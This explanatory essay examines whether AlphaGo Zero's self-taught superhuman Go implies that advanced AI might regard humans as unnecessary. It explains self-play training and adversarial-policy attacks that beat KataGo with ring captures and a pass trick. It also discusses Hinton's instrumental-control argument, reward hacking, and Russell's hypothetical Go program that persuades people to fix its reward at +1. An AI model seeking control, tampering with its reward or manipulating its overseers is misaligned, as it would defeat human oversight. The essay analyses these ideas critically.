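# Does superhuman performance without human data imply that advanced AI could come to see humans as unnecessary?

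## The claim, its steps and the people who make them

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced it in October 2017. Earlier AlphaGo programs had started by studying thousands of games between people, and one of them beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random moves, and it played only against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee.

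Commentators soon described people as unnecessary to the program. The Chinese champion Ke Jie wrote on the social network Weibo that "humans seem redundant in front of its self-improvement", according to CGTN's *New version of AlphaGo can master Weiqi without human help* (2017; Weiqi is the Chinese name for Go). A writer for ScienceAlert called people perhaps the most inefficient resource in the program's search for knowledge, and said it no longer relied on them. The blogger Eugene Wei, in *Chasm of comprehension*, found it "terrifying" that the program had nothing to learn from the best human players. Ke was writing about Go, but remarks like these can easily lead to a more serious worry, that an advanced AI which had learned without people would have no use for them and would pursue goals contrary to their interests.

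That worry rests on an inference with several steps, and the Go result bears on them very unequally.

### How such systems learn

Developers train most AI systems on human data, meaning records of what people did, wrote or preferred. The first AlphaGo learned from such data to predict the moves of strong players. AlphaGo Zero relied on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program acts, the training process scores its actions with a number called the reward, and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. AlphaGo Zero received its reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

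A learner also needs opponents or partners to practise with, and in self-play these are copies or earlier versions of itself. Go suits this method because it is zero-sum. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a copy that plays to win is always a real opponent.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by contrast begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict mostly human-written text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from people's ratings or from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. With a verifier, a language model can practise mathematics for a long time with no person involved, but it still builds on what it learned from mostly human-written text.

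An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or people in general want. It does not have to be malicious or conscious. An AI can also "see" people as unnecessary without being either, if it chooses its actions as if people did not matter.

### Five steps from Go to people

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. An AI became superhuman at Go without human data.
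2. An AI could acquire general abilities in the same way.
3. People would not have shaped the goals of such an AI.
4. It would not value people for their own sake.
5. People would be useless to its goals, or in their way.

From these it is supposed to follow that the AI would discard people or act against them.

Only the opening statement is an established fact, and it concerns skill at one game. The extension to general abilities is a forecast. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, disputed it in an interview, ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017). He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero depends on unlimited play inside a perfect simulator, and that few tasks in the world come with one. A Go program can lose a million games without harm, but a surgeon or a diplomat cannot practise that way, which is why people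 rely on background knowledge and learn more from each example. Kambhampati also thought the arguments for AI as a threat to humankind far-fetched. The shortage of simulators does not support that separate opinion by itself, because an AI might get its general abilities from human data and still be dangerous.

The third step moves from what an AI can do to what its goals are. Someone could accept that machines will learn everything without human examples and still hold that designers will choose the machines' goals. The fourth step moves from where goals come from to what they contain. People may carefully shape a goal that doesn't involve people, such as "win at Go." The last step concerns the AI's circumstances, namely what people can do to help or stop it.

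### What "unnecessary" means

The inference is persuasive largely because "unnecessary" can mean that people are not needed as a source of data, that they are not useful to the AI's goals, or that the AI does not value them for their own sake. People can be unnecessary in the first sense without being unnecessary in the other two. Someone who learned French from recordings, with no teacher, may still depend on French customers for a living and love a French husband for his own sake.

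Someone can also need people as a source of knowledge without caring about them at all. A confidence trickster, for example, learns the trade by studying people closely, and so needs them in this way more than most of us do. A language model trained on a large part of what humanity wrote could in principle also depend on people for its knowledge without caring about them.

The Go result shows that people were not needed as a source of data for that game. Concluding that people would be useless to an advanced AI, or worthless to it, changes the meaning of "unnecessary", and each change needs a further argument. Ke's word "redundant" makes it easy to confuse these meanings because it can describe both a spare part and a dismissed employee.

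AlphaGo Zero fits all three descriptions. It learned without human games, it needs no human advice to pick a move, and its reward depends only on the result of the game. This harms nobody, because all it can do is place stones. So even an AI that doesn't need people in any sense is dangerous only if it can also affect them and its goals give it a reason to.

Being unnecessary is different from being an obstacle. A disused railway line is unnecessary to the farmer whose land it crosses, but it becomes an obstacle only when the farmer wants to plough across it. People would be an obstacle to an AI if they held something its goals required, or if they were likely to switch it off or change its goals. This could be true even of useful people. The engineers who keep a data centre supplied with power are useful to the system running there, but they are also the people best placed to cut the power.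 The fifth step treats "useless" and "in the way" as the same, but the hostile conclusion requires people to be in the way, and showing that they are useless does not establish that.

### How much the Go result could show

People who cite AlphaGo Zero to argue that advanced AI could come to see humans as unnecessary seldom say how much they think it shows. They could mean that self-play results prove advanced AI would discard people, that the results make this more likely, or only that the results don't rule it out.

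The result does not prove the conclusion, because the conclusion could be false even if the result is true. For example, every laboratory could have stopped at board games after DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero.

The claim about probability is more interesting, and the theory of probability gives it an exact meaning. Write $E$ for the Go result and $H$ for the feared outcome, and suppose that $H$ is neither certain nor impossible to begin with. Then

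$$P(H \mid E) > P(H) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(E \mid H) > P(E \mid \text{not } H).$$

The result supports the outcome if it was more to be expected in a world heading for that outcome than in one that is not. This is a low bar, and the five steps make it easy to see why. Since the first is already a fact, the probability that the rest of the chain holds is

$$P(2)\cdot P(3 \mid 2)\cdot P(4 \mid 2,3)\cdot P(5 \mid 2,3,4).$$

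Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that the Go result raises the probability of step 2, general abilities without human data, from 0.4 to 0.6, and that each of the three remaining factors stays at 0.5. The probability of the whole chain then rises by half, from 0.05 to 0.075, even though the result gives no information about goals or the treatment of people. AlphaGo Zero can therefore count as evidence for the feared outcome while leaving nearly all of the uncertainty in place. The size of the shift matters, and so does whether anything bears on the later factors.

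The weakest claim is that superhuman performance without human data does not rule out advanced AI coming to see humans as unnecessary. This is true but nearly uninformative, because the performance of a pocket calculator, or of a program that learned Go from human games, does not rule it out either.

An AI trained on human text might also become misaligned, so a weak step in this argument is no reason to think that AI in general is safe.

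### What Hassabis said about human knowledge

The phrase that people quote most often in this debate comes from DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). David Silver, who led the research, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, wrote that their technique was more powerful than earlier ones "because it is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In context, the sentence is a technical explanation of why a program that learns from its own games need not get stuck near the level of human experts, as one that imitates them may.

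Hassabis and Silver both thought the method would transfer, but they named structured problems such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials, which is a narrow version of the second step. They also called AI "a multiplier for human ingenuity", the opposite of the view of people that the inference needs. Hassabis told journalists that the field was "obviously a long way from full AI" and that he hoped such programs would work alongside scientists and doctors, according to the BBC's *Google DeepMind*. Others have pressed the general version harder. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2017 over what the result implied for general intelligence. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

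### Kissinger and the objectives of AlphaZero

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger went further than DeepMind had in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in *The Atlantic* of June 2018. He stressed that AlphaZero, the successor that taught itself chess and shogi as well as Go, learned without people or data from people, and he asked where AI would be in five years if it could get so far so fast. He also wrote that earlier automation finds means to ends that people prescribe, whereas AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives".

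AlphaZero is not a real instance of the third step. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rules of the game score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training pushes the program towards moves with a better expected score, and the program cannot alter the scoring.

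The researchers changed the objective between one program and the next. AlphaGo Zero estimated its probability of winning, which is all that matters in a game without draws. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero estimated its expected score instead, which affects how it plays. Given a choice between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing, a program that maximizes its probability of winning will take the even chance, because a draw counts for nothing. For a program that maximizes its expected score, the two options are equal, because both have an expected score of zero. People at DeepMind decided how AlphaZero would value a draw.

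Kissinger's sentence is defensible if "objectives" includes intermediate aims, because AlphaZero found some of those for itself. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings, though no one had told it that openings were worth having. But on this reading, the sentence no longer supports the idea that people had no hand in the program's goals. Later in the same essay, Kissinger wrote that AI in games "knows only one purpose: to win".

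People can influence an AI through its data and through its objective, and removing one influence does not remove the other. AlphaZero learned without human games, but people chose its goal. This counts against the third step as a general rule. It offers little reassurance about the fourth, because AlphaZero's goal made no mention of people, and designers who do try to write a good objective may get something else. In reward hacking, for example, a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

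Kissinger's main concern was that people would lose the habit of explaining the world to themselves. He also wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas when they faced the Spanish, but he thought an AI was more likely to misread its instructions than to turn on its creators.

A year later Kissinger returned to the subject with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT. Their Atlantic article, *The Metamorphosis*, again centres on AlphaZero, which it presents as a paradox because the program found moves that looked wrong to strong players and nobody could explain how it had arrived at them. But the three reversed Kissinger's earlier position on goals, writing that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". They also quoted the founder of DeepMind, which made AlphaZero, as calling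 the program's chess proof that sophisticated AI was free of the limits of human knowledge. Silver and Hassabis had used nearly the same words in 2017 about one technique for playing Go. Applying them to "sophisticated AI" takes the second step without arguing for it.

### Hinton on power stations and on AlphaGo's path

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, comes closest to making the whole inference. In May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google, he told a conference at MIT that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He said that digital intelligence might let people stay for a time "to keep the power stations running", but perhaps no longer than that. Sara Brown reported the remark, which quickly became famous, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In this scenario, people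 survive as long as they do a job for the AI, on the assumption that it does not value them otherwise.

The full exchange, transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, comes even closer to the inference. An audience member objected that AI learns only what people teach it and asked how it could then be an existential threat. Hinton answered with the example of AlphaZero, which has one part that evaluates positions, another that proposes moves, and a search that works through possible sequences of moves. He said that without the search, the other two parts could still play decent chess if trained on expert games. In his view, chatbots were at that stage and would get much smarter once they could reason internally and check whether their beliefs were consistent with each other.

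Hinton used AlphaZero to argue that AI could outgrow its teachers, not that such an AI would have goals of its own. His argument about goals does not depend on self-play. He argued that evolution gave people built-in goals, such as avoiding pain, but AI has none, so if people can put the right goals in, "maybe it'll all be okay". But he also argued that someone will let AI systems set sub-goals, and that gaining more control is a good sub-goal for almost any purpose. Researchers call a goal that is sought because it helps to reach other goals an instrumental goal. On this account, people become an obstacle because the AI seeks control, whatever data it trained on. Human data can even make matters worse, since Hinton expected AI to learn manipulation from novels and from Machiavelli.

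The Associated Press article *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reports that other researchers were divided over Hinton's warning. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton, was "pretty much aligned" with him. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, thought such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Gomez was objecting to talk of chatbots getting hold of nuclear weapons. His objection concerns how an AI would do harm and does not address the earlier steps.

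Hinton put the link between not being valued and being discarded more bluntly in August 2025, when he proposed that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. Esther Shein quotes his reason in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." An AI might also be indifferent to people and leave them alone, like the farmer with the railway line. Hinton needs the sub-goal argument to exclude this possibility.

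*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published on June 1, reports that he returned to the example of Go at a meeting in New York in late May, saying that language models are on the path AlphaGo took. AlphaGo went from copying experts to easily beating them once it generated its own training data. He said a language model could do something similar by reasoning from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. The contradiction shows that something has to change, so the model can learn from it without new outside data. This is a modified form of the second step, because the comparison is with the version of AlphaGo that began with human games. Language models likewise begin with human text, and the claim is that they can stop depending on it.

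Hinton disagrees with the third step of the inference. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, but in New York he attributed the danger to companies racing to build the cleverest system, which leaves little effort for building one that cares about people. "And we can still do that", he said of making AI care. He also thought the choice of training data affected an AI's character, and asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. That view implies that people have some influence over what an advanced AI wants.

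None of the three men, Hassabis, Kissinger and Hinton, asserts the whole chain in these statements. The journalists who seem to assert it mostly leave out the middle steps. Silicon UK, after reporting on AlphaGo Zero, said the news would trigger the concerns of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about the end of humanity, but did not explain why. An UnHerd commentary moved from the same program to computers that we cannot understand or fully control, but the hostile party in it was a foreign power.

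The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the 2026 talk within days, in *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, objecting to Hinton's description of AI systems as beings. Language models, he wrote, are "interactive fiction" trained to predict how actual beings talk, and their fluent output is mimicry, which tells us very little about inner states. He may well be right, but the comparison with AlphaGo doesn't depend on AI systems being beings. AlphaGo Zero isn't one, and it still beats everyone at Go. Marcus's reply is more relevant to what counts as evidence about an AI's goals. If a chatbot wrote that humans are unnecessary, that would be poor evidence that it acts on this view, because people have been writing stories about machines that talk this way for a century, and the model was trained on them.

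## How programs learned superhuman Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without human games, so the first step of the inference is true, but it still relied on people. Its training shows what replaced the human games and what its developers still supplied.

### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The search is a procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations of the game. Silver and colleagues write the network as

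$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $s$ is the position on the board, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $f_\theta$ is the function they define. The output $p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for playing at each of the 361 points and one for passing. The output $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player about to move, where +1 means a sure win and −1 a sure loss. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

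Before each move, the program builds a tree of positions that could follow from the present one. For every move in the tree it stores $P$, the probability that the network gave the move; $N$, the number of times the search has tried it; and $Q$, the average of the network's predictions $v$ for the positions the search has reached through it. The search makes many passes through this tree. On each pass it starts at the present position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

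$$Q + P\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits}}}{1+N},$$

where the total counts visits to all the moves available at that point. (The real formula multiplies the second term by a constant, which is 1 here for simplicity.) The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits to a move add up.

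Suppose the search has made 100 visits and has only two moves to consider. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits. Move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.4 and 20 visits. Their scores are

$$A:\; 0.50 + 0.6\cdot\frac{10}{81} \approx 0.574, \qquad B:\; 0.45 + 0.4\cdot\frac{10}{21} \approx 0.640.$$

The search tries B because it has explored B much less than A, even though A has the better average and the network gives A a higher probability. It follows B to a position it has not evaluated before, runs the network on that position and includes the result in B's average. If the network rates the position a sure loss (−1) for the player choosing between A and B, B's average drops to about 0.381 and its score to about 0.564, so the search tries A next. A milder rating, such as −0.6, would leave B narrowly ahead.

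In training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 search passes for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picked each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it, to keep the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move.

### How the search trains the network

The visit counts usually favour stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities do, because the search takes account of positions further down the tree. The share of visits that each move received is called $\pi$. In the example, the search gave A and B shares of 0.8 and 0.2, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards $\pi$, so that the network comes to favour the stronger moves before any search. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on those.

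The network guides the search and the search corrects the network, so the process would be circular without the outside information that the rules of Go supply. The program plays both sides of a game to the end, and the rules determine who won. Every position in the game then receives a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. At the end of a game, the label comes directly from the score. Over many games, training carries that information back to earlier and earlier positions.

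The program learns by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi\cdot\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result. If the network predicted 0.5 and the player won, this term is $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. The second term multiplies the search's share for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and changes the sign. For the two moves above it is about 0.592, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.500 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and $c$ is a small constant, 0.0001. This term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

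The targets come from the search and the final score, both of which the program produces by playing under the rules, so none of these terms contains a human move.

Silver and his team used the best version of the program so far to supply the games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against that version and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The researchers also added random noise to the network's suggestions for the current position, so that the search would sometimes try moves the network underrated.

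### Three days and forty days

In its first full run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer new variations on them. Surprisingly, it mastered the "ladder" only late in training, although this chain of threatened captures, which can run across the whole board, is among the first things people learn.

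After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the match conditions used against Lee, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, and its opponent ran on 48.

A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version of AlphaGo Zero beat its strongest opponent, AlphaGo Master, 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also took in hand-designed descriptions of the position. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

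| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The match against Master is imperfect evidence that human games hold a program back, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and parts of their search. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same kind of loss, with less weight on predicting the result, and trained the network to predict the human's move instead of the search's shares.

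The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger self-taught network after 40 days. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Training on human games never rewarded the network for finding a better move than the one the person had played. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. Its text says the network trained on human games did, but its table of errors indicates that the self-taught one did.

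In this experiment, learning by self-play clearly produced a stronger program than imitating human games. Human games gave Go programs a head start that became unnecessary once a program could generate millions of games of its own. The experiment doesn't show that human games harm a program that later trains by self-play.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero used nearly the same method, with separate training for each of its three games. It won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaZero paper that it searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero could search fewer positions because its trained network narrowed the search to the most promising moves.

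AlphaZero's search still used the rules of the game to work out what the board would look like after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, did not. Its search relied on a network that learned to predict what planning requires: the reward, the likely result and the promising moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and learned 57 Atari video games. People still programmed the games it practised on, and software applied the rules, provided the legal moves in the actual position and reported the result.

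### What people still supplied

Silver and his colleagues were careful about this. They listed the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero used, and wrote that it had no other. Together with the general engineering that they describe elsewhere in the paper, the human contribution to AlphaGo Zero was as follows:

- **The rules.** The program received the legal moves in each position, and its search used the rules to simulate what came next.
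- **The definition of winning.** The researchers chose a scoring system that a computer can apply mechanically, because the usual human systems are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. They also ended every game after 722 moves at the latest.
- **The network's design.** They presented the board to the network as a 19-by-19 image and took the network's structure from image recognition. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important.
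- **The search method.** They programmed the tree search and used an automatic procedure to tune its settings.
- **The hardware.** The network trained on 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers, on top of the machines that played the games.

The list contains no advice on how to play well. The researchers even let the program fill in its own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling them is usually disastrous, and every earlier program had excluded such moves.

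Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that DeepMind had nevertheless overstated its case by describing AlphaGo Zero's starting point as "tabula rasa", or a blank slate, in the AlphaGo Zero paper. He described a mind's abilities as depending on its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have minimal built-in algorithms and no built-in representations or knowledge, so it would have to learn everything else from experience. AlphaGo Zero started with more than that. Its programmers built in tree search, so the program never had to discover the idea of looking ahead. They also used convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector to every part of the board. Many of the researchers had worked on computer Go for years, and one of them, Fan Hui,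 was a former European champion.

Marcus pointed out that an earlier DeepMind system had come closer to a blank slate. It learned Atari games from screen pixels and the score, without built-in rules or tree search. He suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed. He concluded that AlphaGo showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

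Some of DeepMind's own measurements support him. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four network designs on the same collection of self-play games. Switching to a more modern type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and making one network predict both the moves and the result added about another 600. Both changes were human ideas, and together they raised the rating by far more than the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, also benefited from human ideas. It learns by self-play, but its developer added aids such as an input that marks which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, a tactic that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's various improvements made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier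 open programs.

The usual reply is that these aids are small compared with what the programs learned, and general enough to involve little human knowledge of Go. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, took a strong position of this kind in a 2017 debate with Marcus. Marcus proposed ten things that AI might need to have built in, including representations of objects and of cause and effect, and LeCun answered that none of them needed to be built in.

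Later programs did without several of these aids. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, though the two programs also differed in other ways. MuZero planned without being given the rules. Marcus had written that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something doing the same job, worked as well after a comparable amount of training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relies much less on convolution, and trained it only on its own games. With a long search, it reached roughly the level of the best human players. It was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of computing, so Marcus was right that it would not work as well after comparable training, but convolution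 was not essential to reaching that level.

Lookahead search has been the hardest aid to remove. Without it, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days lost more than 2,000 rating points and fell below the level of the 2015 program. Networks have improved since then. Wang and colleagues judge that KataGo's network can compete with top professionals without searching, but it learned to do so by imitating the results of searches.

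Marcus showed that DeepMind went too far in saying, in its paper's title, that its program mastered Go "without human knowledge". But his argument does not challenge the weaker claim that the program used no human data, which is where the inference that AI could see humans as unnecessary starts. His argument matters more for the step from Go to general abilities. He observed that the method's successes were all in two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information and no chance. Built-in aids that are enough for such games may not be enough for anything else.

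### What the program represents

The only input to AlphaGo Zero's network is a set of 17 grids, each the size of the board. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the current position and the previous seven, eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last shows whose turn it is. The network outputs move probabilities and a predicted result. Training adjusted it to detect whatever patterns of stones help predict good moves and winners.

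The input to AlphaGo Zero's network represents the opponent only as stones of the other colour, with no information about who placed them. Strong play in a zero-sum game does not require that information. If the opponent were Lee Sedol, only his moves would distinguish him from a copy of AlphaGo Zero.

The program doesn't represent itself either. No grid records that a computer is running it, how much electricity the computer uses, or whether somebody is about to turn it off. If an engineer unplugged the machine, the game would stop, but no position the network evaluates corresponds to that event. Switching off is not a move in Go, so the search can't find a way to prevent it, as it can with the capture of a group of stones.

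AlphaGo Zero therefore cannot have any view of humans, including whether they are necessary or an obstacle. We can describe people as unnecessary to it only in the sense that we could say the same of a thermostat.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers what would have to change before a Go program could act outside the game. AlphaGo cannot tamper with its own reward because the board is the only world it has. Russell imagines a much more ambitious program that tries to explain everything it observes. If it assumed that the world was a Go board, it could not explain where its opponent's moves come from or what carries out its own decisions. It would have to work out that it runs on a computer, that other beings exist, and how the computer and its own code operate. It could then try to communicate with those beings through patterns of stones, and might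 eventually persuade them to give it a constant reward of +1, whatever happened on the board.

Russell's story shows how much a program would have to learn, beyond how to play Go, before it could act on the world. AlphaGo Zero's training does not push it to learn these things, because a correct theory of computer chips would not help it predict the winner of a game and so would not lower the training loss. More training of the same kind should make it better at Go, but there's no reason to expect it to produce a theory of the world outside the game. Russell's program needs a different design, one that looks for explanations and pursues its reward by any means it can find.

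People are also useful to Russell's program, even though it no longer needs them to teach it Go. They control the reward, so it has to win them over to get it.

AlphaGo Zero had no information about the world outside the board, but that limitation doesn't carry over to other AI systems. A language model's training text contains a great deal about people, computers and off-switches, so the model starts with much of the information that Russell's program had to discover through a Go board.

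### How people and programs beat superhuman Go players

These programs are superhuman against ordinary opponents. But when an opponent plays in a way they have rarely encountered, some of them lose to moves that a human amateur could easily handle.

Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's replies as if the program itself were choosing them. The adversary's search predicted them with KataGo's own network instead, so it could look for positions where KataGo in particular would go wrong. The adversary started with random parameters and learned without human games.

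The first attack, which was close to a trick, got KataGo to pass when its evaluation showed a comfortable lead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game at a point where the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attack never worked again.

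The second attack was more serious. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It lost 97% of the games when running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

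The adversary is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a single rating for each player cannot describe them.

A person can learn the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server unconnected with the research team. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other strong programs: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

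KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. This soon protected it from the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three more thorough defences: KataGo's continued practice on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other, and a vision transformer, used to test whether convolution caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers got past all three, winning 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively even when the defenders used 65,536 simulations a move. Training against known attacks took little compute and helped defenders beat those attacks almost every time, but they still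 lost to variations that people can barely tell apart from the originals.

The cause is still unsettled. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution teaches the network a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large rings. But the transformer lost too, which suggests that convolution isn't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits may never reach the positions it misjudges. They don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Human games might not have helped either, because strong players seldom let such a ring form. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining a convolutional network with a transformer greatly reduced the success of a ring attack that had worked about 70% of the time, but Tseng and colleagues note that such a hybrid remains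 vulnerable.

These defeats show that AlphaGo-style training can produce a program that beats every professional but lacks something a novice can learn in minutes. They don't show that people could generally compete with such programs. People needed another AI to find KataGo's weakness, and the program had been public for years before anyone exploited it.

The programs remain stronger than humans in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a handicap of two extra stones in his favor, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had asked for the stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". KataGo won the first game after playing an unusual second move. Shin thought the move might be a slight mistake, but it upset his month of preparation.

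Shin won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in the last game Shin avoided fighting, concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought Shin might need as many as six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, credited the ten years people had spent training with AI, and thought that without them winning with a three-stone handicap would have been hard. Shin, however, wouldn't promise to beat KataGo regularly with two stones.

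Shin also said the program's weakness might be that it is too perfect, because it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. A losing human player looks for moves that will confuse the opponent. KataGo's search calculates the opponent's replies as if the opponent played much like KataGo, so a move gains little value in the search just from being hard for a human to answer.

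## Whether learning without human data extends beyond board games

AlphaGo Zero could replace human games with its own because Go meets three conditions. Its rules are exact, so a computer can apply them without judgement. Practice is harmless and uses only computing time. A computer can also score every finished game correctly. The second step of the inference, from Go to general abilities, depends largely on which other tasks meet these conditions.

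| Task | Exact rules | Cheap, harmless practice | Automatic and correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proving theorems in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whether the proof is valid |
| Writing computer programs | Yes | Mostly | Partly, because tests can miss errors |
| Inventing ways to train AI | Partly | No, because each trial needs a training run | Partly |
| Writing essays | No | Yes | No |
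| Surgery | No | No | No |

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI can easily write a million essays, but no program can reliably tell which of them are good. Engineers can build a simulator for surgery, but an AI that practises in it also learns the simulator's mistakes.

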